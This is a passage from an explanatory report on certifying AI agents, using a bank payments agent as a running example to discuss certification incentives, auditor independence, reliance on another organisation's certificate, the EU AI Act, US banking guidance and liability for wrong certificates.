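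A stronger version of the insurance argument would make cover compulsory. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses proposals for governments to license private organisations to certify the developers of the most advanced models. Developers would usually choose and pay these organisations, which the paper describes as a serious flaw. It argues instead for mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. This would remove the fourth row of the table and, if the insurer did the assessment itself, the third. The proposal concerns frontier developers, and harms outside the policy would remain uncovered. For payments agents, a bank could create part of the same incentive by requiring suppliers to carry a minimum amount of cover on which the bank is entitled to claim.

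### When a certificate separates good agents from bad

A certificate helps bank B if suppliers of good agents find it worth obtaining and suppliers of bad ones do not. In the earlier example, the better payments agent was worth 100 a month to the bank and cost 80 a month to supply, while the worse one was worth 40 a month. If bank B believes the certificate, a supplier of the worse agent who obtains one can charge 60 a month more, or 720 a year.

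Suppose each attempt at the certificate costs 120. Applying is worthwhile for the worse supplier if

chance of passing × 720 > 120

which means a chance above one in six, or about 17%. If the chance is only 5%, the worse supplier expects to gain 36 and stays away. The better supplier passes, sells at 100 and keeps 120 a year after paying for the test. The certificate has separated them.

Now suppose the worse agent passes 30% of the time and both kinds of supplier apply in equal numbers. About 23% of certified agents are then bad, so bank B should pay only about 86 a month for one. The worse supplier still profits from applying, but the better supplier earns about 74 a year before paying for the test and loses money after paying for it. A lax certificate can therefore leave the careful supplier no better off than if no certificate existed.

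Raising the fee is a poor remedy. It deters some bad applicants, but above 240 a year it would also drive out the good supplier in this example. A test that is harder mainly for bad agents is a better remedy. Unlimited free retakes have the opposite effect, because they help bad agents most. But if a supplier fails, repairs its agent and then passes a fresh test, the certification process has led to a better agent.

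### Trust seals on websites

Benjamin Edelman tested whether a weak certificate attracts the wrong applicants in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011). In the 2000s, websites could display a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which relied heavily on what sites reported about themselves. Edelman compared certified sites with roughly half a million others, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service whose software visited websites, downloaded their programs and signed up for their emails. SiteAdvisor flagged sites for practices such as distributing spyware or sending large amounts of spam.

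SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified ones. A visitor who relied on the seal would therefore have been more than twice as likely to choose an untrustworthy site. The Better Business Bureau's seal had stricter entry rules, and the sites that carried it were slightly more trustworthy than average.

The comparison does not show that the TRUSTe seal made any site worse. Sites with something to hide may have had more to gain from a seal, and nearly 95% of the certified sites were fine. The seal covered privacy policies, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and harmful software, so some of the bad sites may have kept the promises that TRUSTe had checked. This mismatch still matters because visitors saw a general badge of trust, and few would have known what it covered.

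AIUC-1 involves far more testing than the TRUSTe seal did, so there is no reason to expect the same result. The study applies more closely to the self-reported scores and unaudited profiles that some agent registries publish. It also suggests that any certification scheme could check its certificates after a year by comparing incidents per 10,000 tasks for certified agents and similar uncertified ones. If the certified agents did no better, either the tests measured the wrong things or the certificate attracted the wrong suppliers.

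### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They left 240 under the ordinary system and moved 233 to a new one with four changes:

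- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so not all of the improvement came from using better firms. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most.

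This is much stronger evidence than the credit-rating analogy, because the experiment assigned plants to the new system at random. But it made all four changes at once, so it cannot show how much central payment would achieve without the repeated readings. Gujarat's regulator could also require audits and punish polluters, powers that a voluntary scheme for agents lacks. A supplier that dislikes its randomly assigned tester can leave for another scheme.

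The design would otherwise suit payments agents quite well. Suppliers could pay a fixed fee into a pool run by a registry or an industry body, which would assign one of several approved testers and pay it the same amount whether the agent passed or failed. A second tester would then check a fifth of the cases. Because an agent's results can vary between runs, the second tester should regrade the stored records of some runs to check the grading alone, and rerun other cases, which could reveal that the first tester used a different set-up or left out bad runs.

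AIUC-1 could not fully adopt random assignment while AIUC runs all the technical tests itself. AIUC could assign auditors at random, but they assess only part of the evidence. To apply the lesson to the behavioural tests, AIUC would have to accredit several independent testing laboratories or let an outside body repeat a sample of its tests. Repeating a sample would be simpler and would not require AIUC to give up its insurance business.

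### The case for public-interest certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues for moving certification further from the industry. The Digital Trust Council published it in July 2026. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish a responsible process from a trustworthy result. A supplier can have a safety team, a risk register and good test scores, and its product may still do customers no good. They set five requirements for a certification scheme:

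| Requirement | What it might mean for payments agents |
|---|---|
| Comparable results | Bank B can rank two agents on the same measures |
| Evaluation of the deployed system | The evidence covers bank A's tools, staff and live incidents |
| Evidence of benefit as well as risk | Customers receive their money sooner than they did with clerks alone |
| Independent governance | The certifier has no conflict of interest with the AI industry and publishes its methods |
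| A signal that the market can use | A bank's purchasing department can understand the result and act on it |

AIUC-1 already partly provides the last of these, since a buyer can ask for the certificate by name. It covers benefit less well, because almost all its requirements are about preventing harm. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think rules of this kind turn a minimum into a target. Once a supplier has met the requirements, it has no reason to show that the agent is worth using.

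Measuring an agent's benefit is appealing but difficult. If bank A resolves failed payments in two days instead of five after installing the agent, the improvement could be due to the bank also hiring more clerks or simplifying its forms in the same month. A fair comparison would assign payments at random to the agent or to clerks, but the result would still partly reflect how bank A is organised.

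Certification schemes for AI agents could borrow from three other fields. Medicine grades evidence, from expert opinion up to randomised trials, so a scheme could issue an entry-level certificate on modest evidence and demand more for higher tiers. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, awards four levels and does not require a perfect result on every criterion. For payments agents, the LEED model would need minimum requirements at every tier, so that faster service could not offset an attempt to release money without approval. SOC 2 became almost compulsory without a law because large companies refused to buy from suppliers that lacked it.

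Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that industry can capture a certification body. They call for independent oversight and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results, but do not specify who would pay. A non-profit certifier funded by fees from the suppliers it certifies faces much the same risk of capture as a commercial one. The Gujarat design is one way to address this, and a levy on banks that use agents would be another.

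The paper answers three objections. One is that organisations cannot yet measure what the scheme would require. The paper replies that leading developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, so the main task is to standardise this evidence and have somebody verify it. This is convincing for the entry tier but less so for the upper tiers, because the paper itself argues that existing evidence mostly concerns models and harms, not the benefits of deployed systems. The supplier of bank A's agent may also have far fewer records than a leading developer.

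Another objection is that safety rules should come from law, which has democratic authority and can compel companies to comply. The authors agree that law should set the minimum. Standards would turn it into technical requirements, and certifiers would check compliance. They argue that certification can start before the legislation is in place. A voluntary scheme can move faster, but the worst suppliers can stay out of it, so it cannot replace a legal minimum for agents that move money.

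The most practical objection, according to the paper, is that buyers may not care about certification. Many choose by price, speed or brand. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The paper therefore proposes building certification into purchasing rules, investors' checks, insurance prices and regulation, so that it affects decisions even when individual buyers give it little attention.

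This would probably increase demand, but it would also increase the reward for getting a bad agent through. In the earlier example, the certificate was worth 720 a year to the worse supplier, and a 17% chance of passing was enough to make applying worthwhile. If purchasing rules doubled the certificate's value to 1,440, a chance of just over 8% would be enough. A scheme that works tolerably well while few buyers ask for certificates may therefore need harder tests and closer checks on its testers before a regulator or a large bank makes certification a condition of sale.

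## When one organisation can rely on another's certificate

Bank A's certificate does not cover any other bank. If bank B buys the same payments agent, it has no certificate for its own deployment, however good bank A's is. Bank A's certificate still gives bank B evidence, some of which can save bank B work.

To see which parts are useful, bank B can sort the entries on bank A's certificate by what each one depends on.

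| Entry on bank A's certificate | What it depends on | What bank B can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software gives each draft an identifier | The product | Accept it for the same version, then check that bank B's payment system recognises the identifiers |
| 96% of mistyped-number cases correct after a lost confirmation | The product and bank A's payment system | Use it as a forecast and test a sample |
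| No attempt to release money in 300 runs | The model, its instructions and bank A's cases | Use it as background, and block the action in software |
| Employees notice planted errors | Bank A's staff | Ignore it |
| The agent's credential cannot move funds | Bank A's settings | Ignore it and inspect bank B's own credential |

The hospital's billing office can accept less. Only the first row is much use for rejected insurance claims, because bank A's tests included no such work.

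### An acceptance procedure

Bank B could work through five comparisons, starting with the one that determines how much evidence it needs.

1. **Cost of failure.** Bank B lists the worst things the agent could do with the access it will have, and asks whether staff could undo them. If an action is irreversible, bank B should block it in software or run a full test of its own, whatever the certificate shows.
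2. **Versions.** Bank B confirms with the issuer that the certificate is in force, then compares the model, reasoning setting, harness and tools with those it would run. If the model differs, the behavioural results describe another agent and bank B needs a full test. If one tool differs, it can test that tool and the work that uses it.
3. **Scope.** Bank B compares a month of its own cases with the certified claim. Any kind of case outside the claim counts as untested.
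4. **Controls.** For each safeguard in the claim, bank B looks for its own equivalent. If bank A caps each draft at 5,000 and bank B has no cap, bank B should add one or give the agent less to do.
5. **Issuer.** Bank B asks who ran the tests, who paid for them and how many runs failed. If it cannot get the counts, it should use the certificate only to shortlist the agent.

If all five comparisons go well, bank B can skip most of the broad testing that bank A paid for. It still has to run some tests in its own systems:

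- With the agent's live credential, a tester tries to release money, change permissions and contact a customer.
- The tester drops the payment system's reply to a draft and counts how many drafts exist afterwards.
- The agent handles about 40 recent cases with conflicting records and a sample of routine ones.
- The agent receives card disputes and other work that it should refuse.
- After launch, bank B plants errors in some drafts to see whether its own employees notice them.

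Bank B may also give bank A's runs partial weight. It needs 300 clean runs to support an upper bound of 1.0% on the rate of a prohibited action. If it counts each of bank A's 300 runs as half a run, it needs only 150 of its own. No study has established the right weight for payments agents, so the choice should depend on how much harm a failure would cause. Half might be reasonable for an action that software already blocks, but bank B should count none of bank A's runs for an action that nothing blocks.

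For reversible mistakes, the sensible amount of testing depends on volume. Suppose the agent's success rate on conflicting cases is 80% at bank A but only 60% at bank B, where these cases make up 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly payments. Bank B would have 200 more errors a month than it expected. If each costs 30 to correct, a 5,000 test that reveals the problem pays for itself in less than a month. A credit union with 200 failed payments a month and the same mix would have only four extra errors, costing 120. The test would take more than three years to pay for itself there, so it might be better to have clerks check every draft for the first few months and count the mistakes.

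### Accreditation agreements

In some other fields, buyers can accept a foreign certificate without making these comparisons themselves. A laboratory in Japan may test a toy for an importer in Brazil who has never heard of the laboratory. The importer can rely on the report because a Japanese accreditation body has examined the laboratory's competence, and accreditation bodies from other countries have examined the Japanese one. Bodies that pass this peer evaluation sign an agreement to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation built such an agreement for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum built one for certification bodies.

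These agreements cover a laboratory's competence but not its individual results. A competent laboratory can still test an unrepresentative sample, and a government need not accept a foreign report unless its own rules provide for it. Accreditation also normally specifies the kinds of test a laboratory may perform. There is no agreed test for payments agents, so accredited testers might each be competent at a different test.

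### Common Criteria and the limit on recognition

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. Governments in its recognition arrangement accept certificates from one another's national schemes. Some members accept certificates without issuing any. Cyprus joined on those terms in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

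The Common Criteria standard grades evaluations by how deeply the evaluators examined the product, so a product with a higher grade is not necessarily more secure. At evaluation assurance level 1 (EAL1) the product is "functionally tested", at EAL2 "structurally tested", at EAL3 "methodically tested and checked", and at EAL4 "methodically designed, tested and reviewed".

Under the earlier Common Criteria arrangement, members recognised certificates from EAL1 to EAL4. A new arrangement in 2014 lowered the general limit to EAL2. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's information security agency (BSI), describes an exception for certificates based on a *collaborative protection profile*, a shared set of requirements for one type of product. Members recognise these certificates too, provided the evaluators used the profile strictly as intended.

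This exception suggests that the limit exists because deeper evaluations leave more to the evaluator's judgement. An EAL4 certificate from one country may therefore represent more work, or stricter work, than one from another. A shared profile reduces that difference by specifying what evaluators must check. The members seem to have decided to trust one another's simpler evaluations in general, but more demanding ones only where they had agreed on the details.

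Banks could adopt the same rule. They might accept one another's results on a common set of payment cases, where a database shows whether each draft was correct, but not results that depend on an AI judge or an expert's opinion. The table compares some conditions that support recognition elsewhere with the situation for agents.

| Condition | Where it exists | Payments agents now |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed tests for one type of product | Collaborative protection profiles | No common test set |
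| Peer checks on those who approve issuers | Accreditation agreements | AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard |
| A stable product | A fixed version of a firewall | A model may change under the same name |
| Shared news of refused and withdrawn certificates | EU rules for AI assessors | No common register |
| A plan for certificates whose issuer loses its approval | EU rules for AI assessors | No agreed rule |

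The EU AI Act has rules for the last two conditions, set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Act calls an officially approved assessor a *notified body*. Each notified body must tell the others which certificates it has refused, suspended or withdrawn, so a supplier that fails with one cannot hide this when it applies to another. If a notified body loses its approval, the certificates it properly issued can stay valid for nine months, but only if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. Without such a rule, many agents could lose their certification at once because a single issuer lost its approval.

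### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The payments agent would probably not count as high-risk, because it repairs transfers and does not decide who may have an account or a loan. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness would count as high-risk.

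These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone them, partly because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

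Even then, bank B will often receive no independent certificate. Under the Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, assess their own systems without a notified body. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for compliance. The main exception is biometric systems, for which the provider must use a notified body unless it has fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to other uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

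If a provider follows the official standards, its system is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The European Commission reports that CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations responsible for the standards, missed their August 2025 deadline and are still working on them.

A notified body's certificate for a stand-alone system can last up to four years, compared with one month in the draft examples by Hsu and colleagues. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a substantial modification requires a new assessment whenever it occurs. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial. These rules resemble an invalidation list agreed in advance, and like such a list they depend on someone noticing the change.

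The Act also has a rule on reusing evidence. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. In similar cases, the bank may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but it must update any part that no longer applies. Bank B's acceptance procedure applies a similar principle to reliability.

Hsu and colleagues argue that the Act regulates uses and processes but does not measure how reliably a deployed agent operates. For instance, it requires human oversight but has no scale for rating the agent's autonomy. A bank that buys a lending agent in 2028 will therefore still need local tests.

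### The gap in US banking guidance

American supervisors have long expected banks to check the quantitative models they use, including those bought from vendors, a practice known as model risk management. On 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with a new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 in its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI, which the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, describes as "novel and rapidly evolving" in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

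The guidance covers how a bank should validate a vendor's model, which is close to bank B's problem, but it does not apply to agents. It therefore gives bank B no basis for treating a certificate as sufficient and its examiners no common test for rejecting one. Even for ordinary models, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

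Banks still need controls on their agents despite the exclusion. Hsu and colleagues point out that the guidance directs banks to their broader risk-management practices for these systems. They think this gives banks more flexibility but leaves supervisors' expectations undefined. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* likewise concludes that bankers must sort out many of the questions themselves. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Until they issue more specific guidance, bank B should record why it accepted each piece of another bank's evidence, because an examiner may ask.

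### Certified agents on other companies' platforms

So far bank B has been free to refuse the agent. *Delegation Rights* considers certificates that would limit this freedom. Suppose a small business wants its bookkeeping agent to log in to its account at bank B. The owner is already allowed to read statements and make payments there. The paper addresses who should decide whether software may do this for the owner.

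If the platform decides which agents get access, it can protect its systems but also shut out a useful competitor to its own assistant. Fearing this, users and developers invest too little in agents that work on the platform. If the user decides, developers can count on access, but they do not bear all the harm that a careless agent causes to the platform and its other customers. The paper proposes a compromise called *certified delegation*, under which a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but could still refuse an uncertified one.

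In the paper's model, a developer's investment i reduces the expected cost of harm:

K(i) = ρ0 / (1 + ρ1 × i)

Here ρ0 is the expected cost with no investment and ρ1 measures how effectively investment reduces it. The agent earns protected access if K(i) is no higher than a published threshold. In the baseline simulation, ρ0 is 0.15, ρ1 is 2 and the best threshold is 0.0305, so the developer must invest about 1.96. Total welfare falls short of the ideal by 19.5% if the platform decides, 17.5% if the user decides and 9.5% under certification.

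These figures illustrate the argument and do not estimate the effect on any real platform. In the same simulation, certification beat both alternatives only when the threshold lay in a band covering about 17% of the range tried. A looser threshold admitted too much risk, and a stricter one cost too much to meet. The case for certified delegation therefore depends heavily on setting the threshold well.

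Certification has to be specific to a task because the platform must admit an agent for whatever its certificate covers. If one certificate covered everything the bookkeeping agent might do, bank B would have to let it make payments even if it had only been tested on reading statements. Under the proposal, permission to summarise messages would not include permission to send them, and standards would be higher for actions that are irreversible, expensive or harmful to third parties. The user would also have to authorise each task and be able to withdraw that permission without closing the account.

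Bank B could still suspend a certified agent that ignored a withdrawal, overloaded the bank's systems or accessed data without authorisation. It would have to record its reasons, keep emergency suspensions short and give the developer a way to appeal. A buyer that doubts a certificate can choose another product, but a platform such as Bank B would need evidence against the agent before suspending it. The platform therefore has a stronger case than the buyer for compensation if the certificate turns out to be wrong.

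### Who is liable for a wrong certificate

A relying party first has to show that the certificate was wrong, which is harder than showing that the agent failed. Suppose a certificate gives a maximum failure rate of 1% and the relying party finds five failures in 300 payments. An agent with a true rate of 1% would fail at least five times in 300 payments about 18% of the time. Nine failures would be much stronger evidence, because such an agent would fail nine or more times only about 0.4% of the time. The relying party would also have to show that the payments fell within the certified boundary. Bank B could not do this with bank A's certificate, because the boundary excludes bank B.

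*Delegation Rights* proposes that responsibility fall on whoever was best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Applied to the payments agent, this might give the following results:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it first |
|---|---|
| The supplier submitted a different version from the one it sells | The supplier |
| The certification body skipped a test required by its published procedure | The certification body |
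| Bank B switched off employee approval | Bank B |
| The agent failed, but no more often than the certificate allowed | Nobody is at fault, so the contract or insurance decides |

The proposal would hold an independent certifier responsible if it conducts a corrupt or grossly negligent review, leaves conflicts of interest unmanaged, ignores its own procedures, or fails to update its standards after a risk becomes known. A certifier that was careless but not grossly negligent might owe bank B nothing. A stricter rule would protect bank B better, but certifiers would raise their fees to cover the cost and might avoid suppliers with short records.

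The AI Act requires notified bodies to hold liability insurance unless their government takes on the liability. Insurance makes a successful claim more likely to be paid, but does not by itself give bank B the right to make one. Bank B's own insurance may not cover its loss either. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in standard cover, while US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, probably from a small number of cases.

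Bank B should therefore settle liability by contract before it relies on the certificate. It can ask the supplier to guarantee that the delivered version matches the certified one, and ask the certification body to agree in writing that bank B may rely on the report, with liability capped at a stated sum. If the certification body refuses, bank B would have to recover any loss caused by careless testing from the supplier or bear it itself.

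### Small suppliers

Requiring a certificate can exclude a good agent whose supplier is small. If certification costs 60,000 a year, a supplier with 1,000 customers pays 60 per customer, while one with ten pays 6,000 per customer. A shortage of assessors would add to the small supplier's disadvantage, since a large supplier can book tests well ahead and survive a delay.

*Delegation Rights* acknowledges that certification selects agents whose developers can comply cheaply. This is useful if low compliance costs reflect good engineering, but harmful if they reflect a large legal department. The paper recommends published standards, lighter requirements for low-risk tasks, non-discriminatory reviews and a right of appeal. Under the AI Act, notified bodies must keep costs down for small companies without making the assessment less rigorous. Lowering the pass mark for small suppliers would be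 a mistake, because a duplicate payment costs bank B the same whoever built the agent.

Subsidising the fee is better, but more suppliers of bad agents would apply. In the earlier example, the fee was 120 and a certificate was worth 720 a year to the supplier of a bad agent, so applying was worthwhile if the agent had about a 17% chance of passing. If a subsidy cut the fee to 30, a chance of just over 4% would be enough.

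Refunding the fee to small suppliers that pass would avoid most of this problem. A good supplier would pay nothing overall, while a bad one would still need about a 14% chance of passing for it to be worth applying. The refund should come from a separate fund, because a certification body that paid it would earn more by failing agents. Small suppliers would still need enough cash to pay the fee upfront.

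Buyers can lower the barrier by asking for evidence rather than a particular certificate. Bank B could accept results on an agreed set of cases from any competent tester, or run those cases itself for a supplier that cannot afford a tester. It already has to run local tests for every agent, so the extra cost may be modest.
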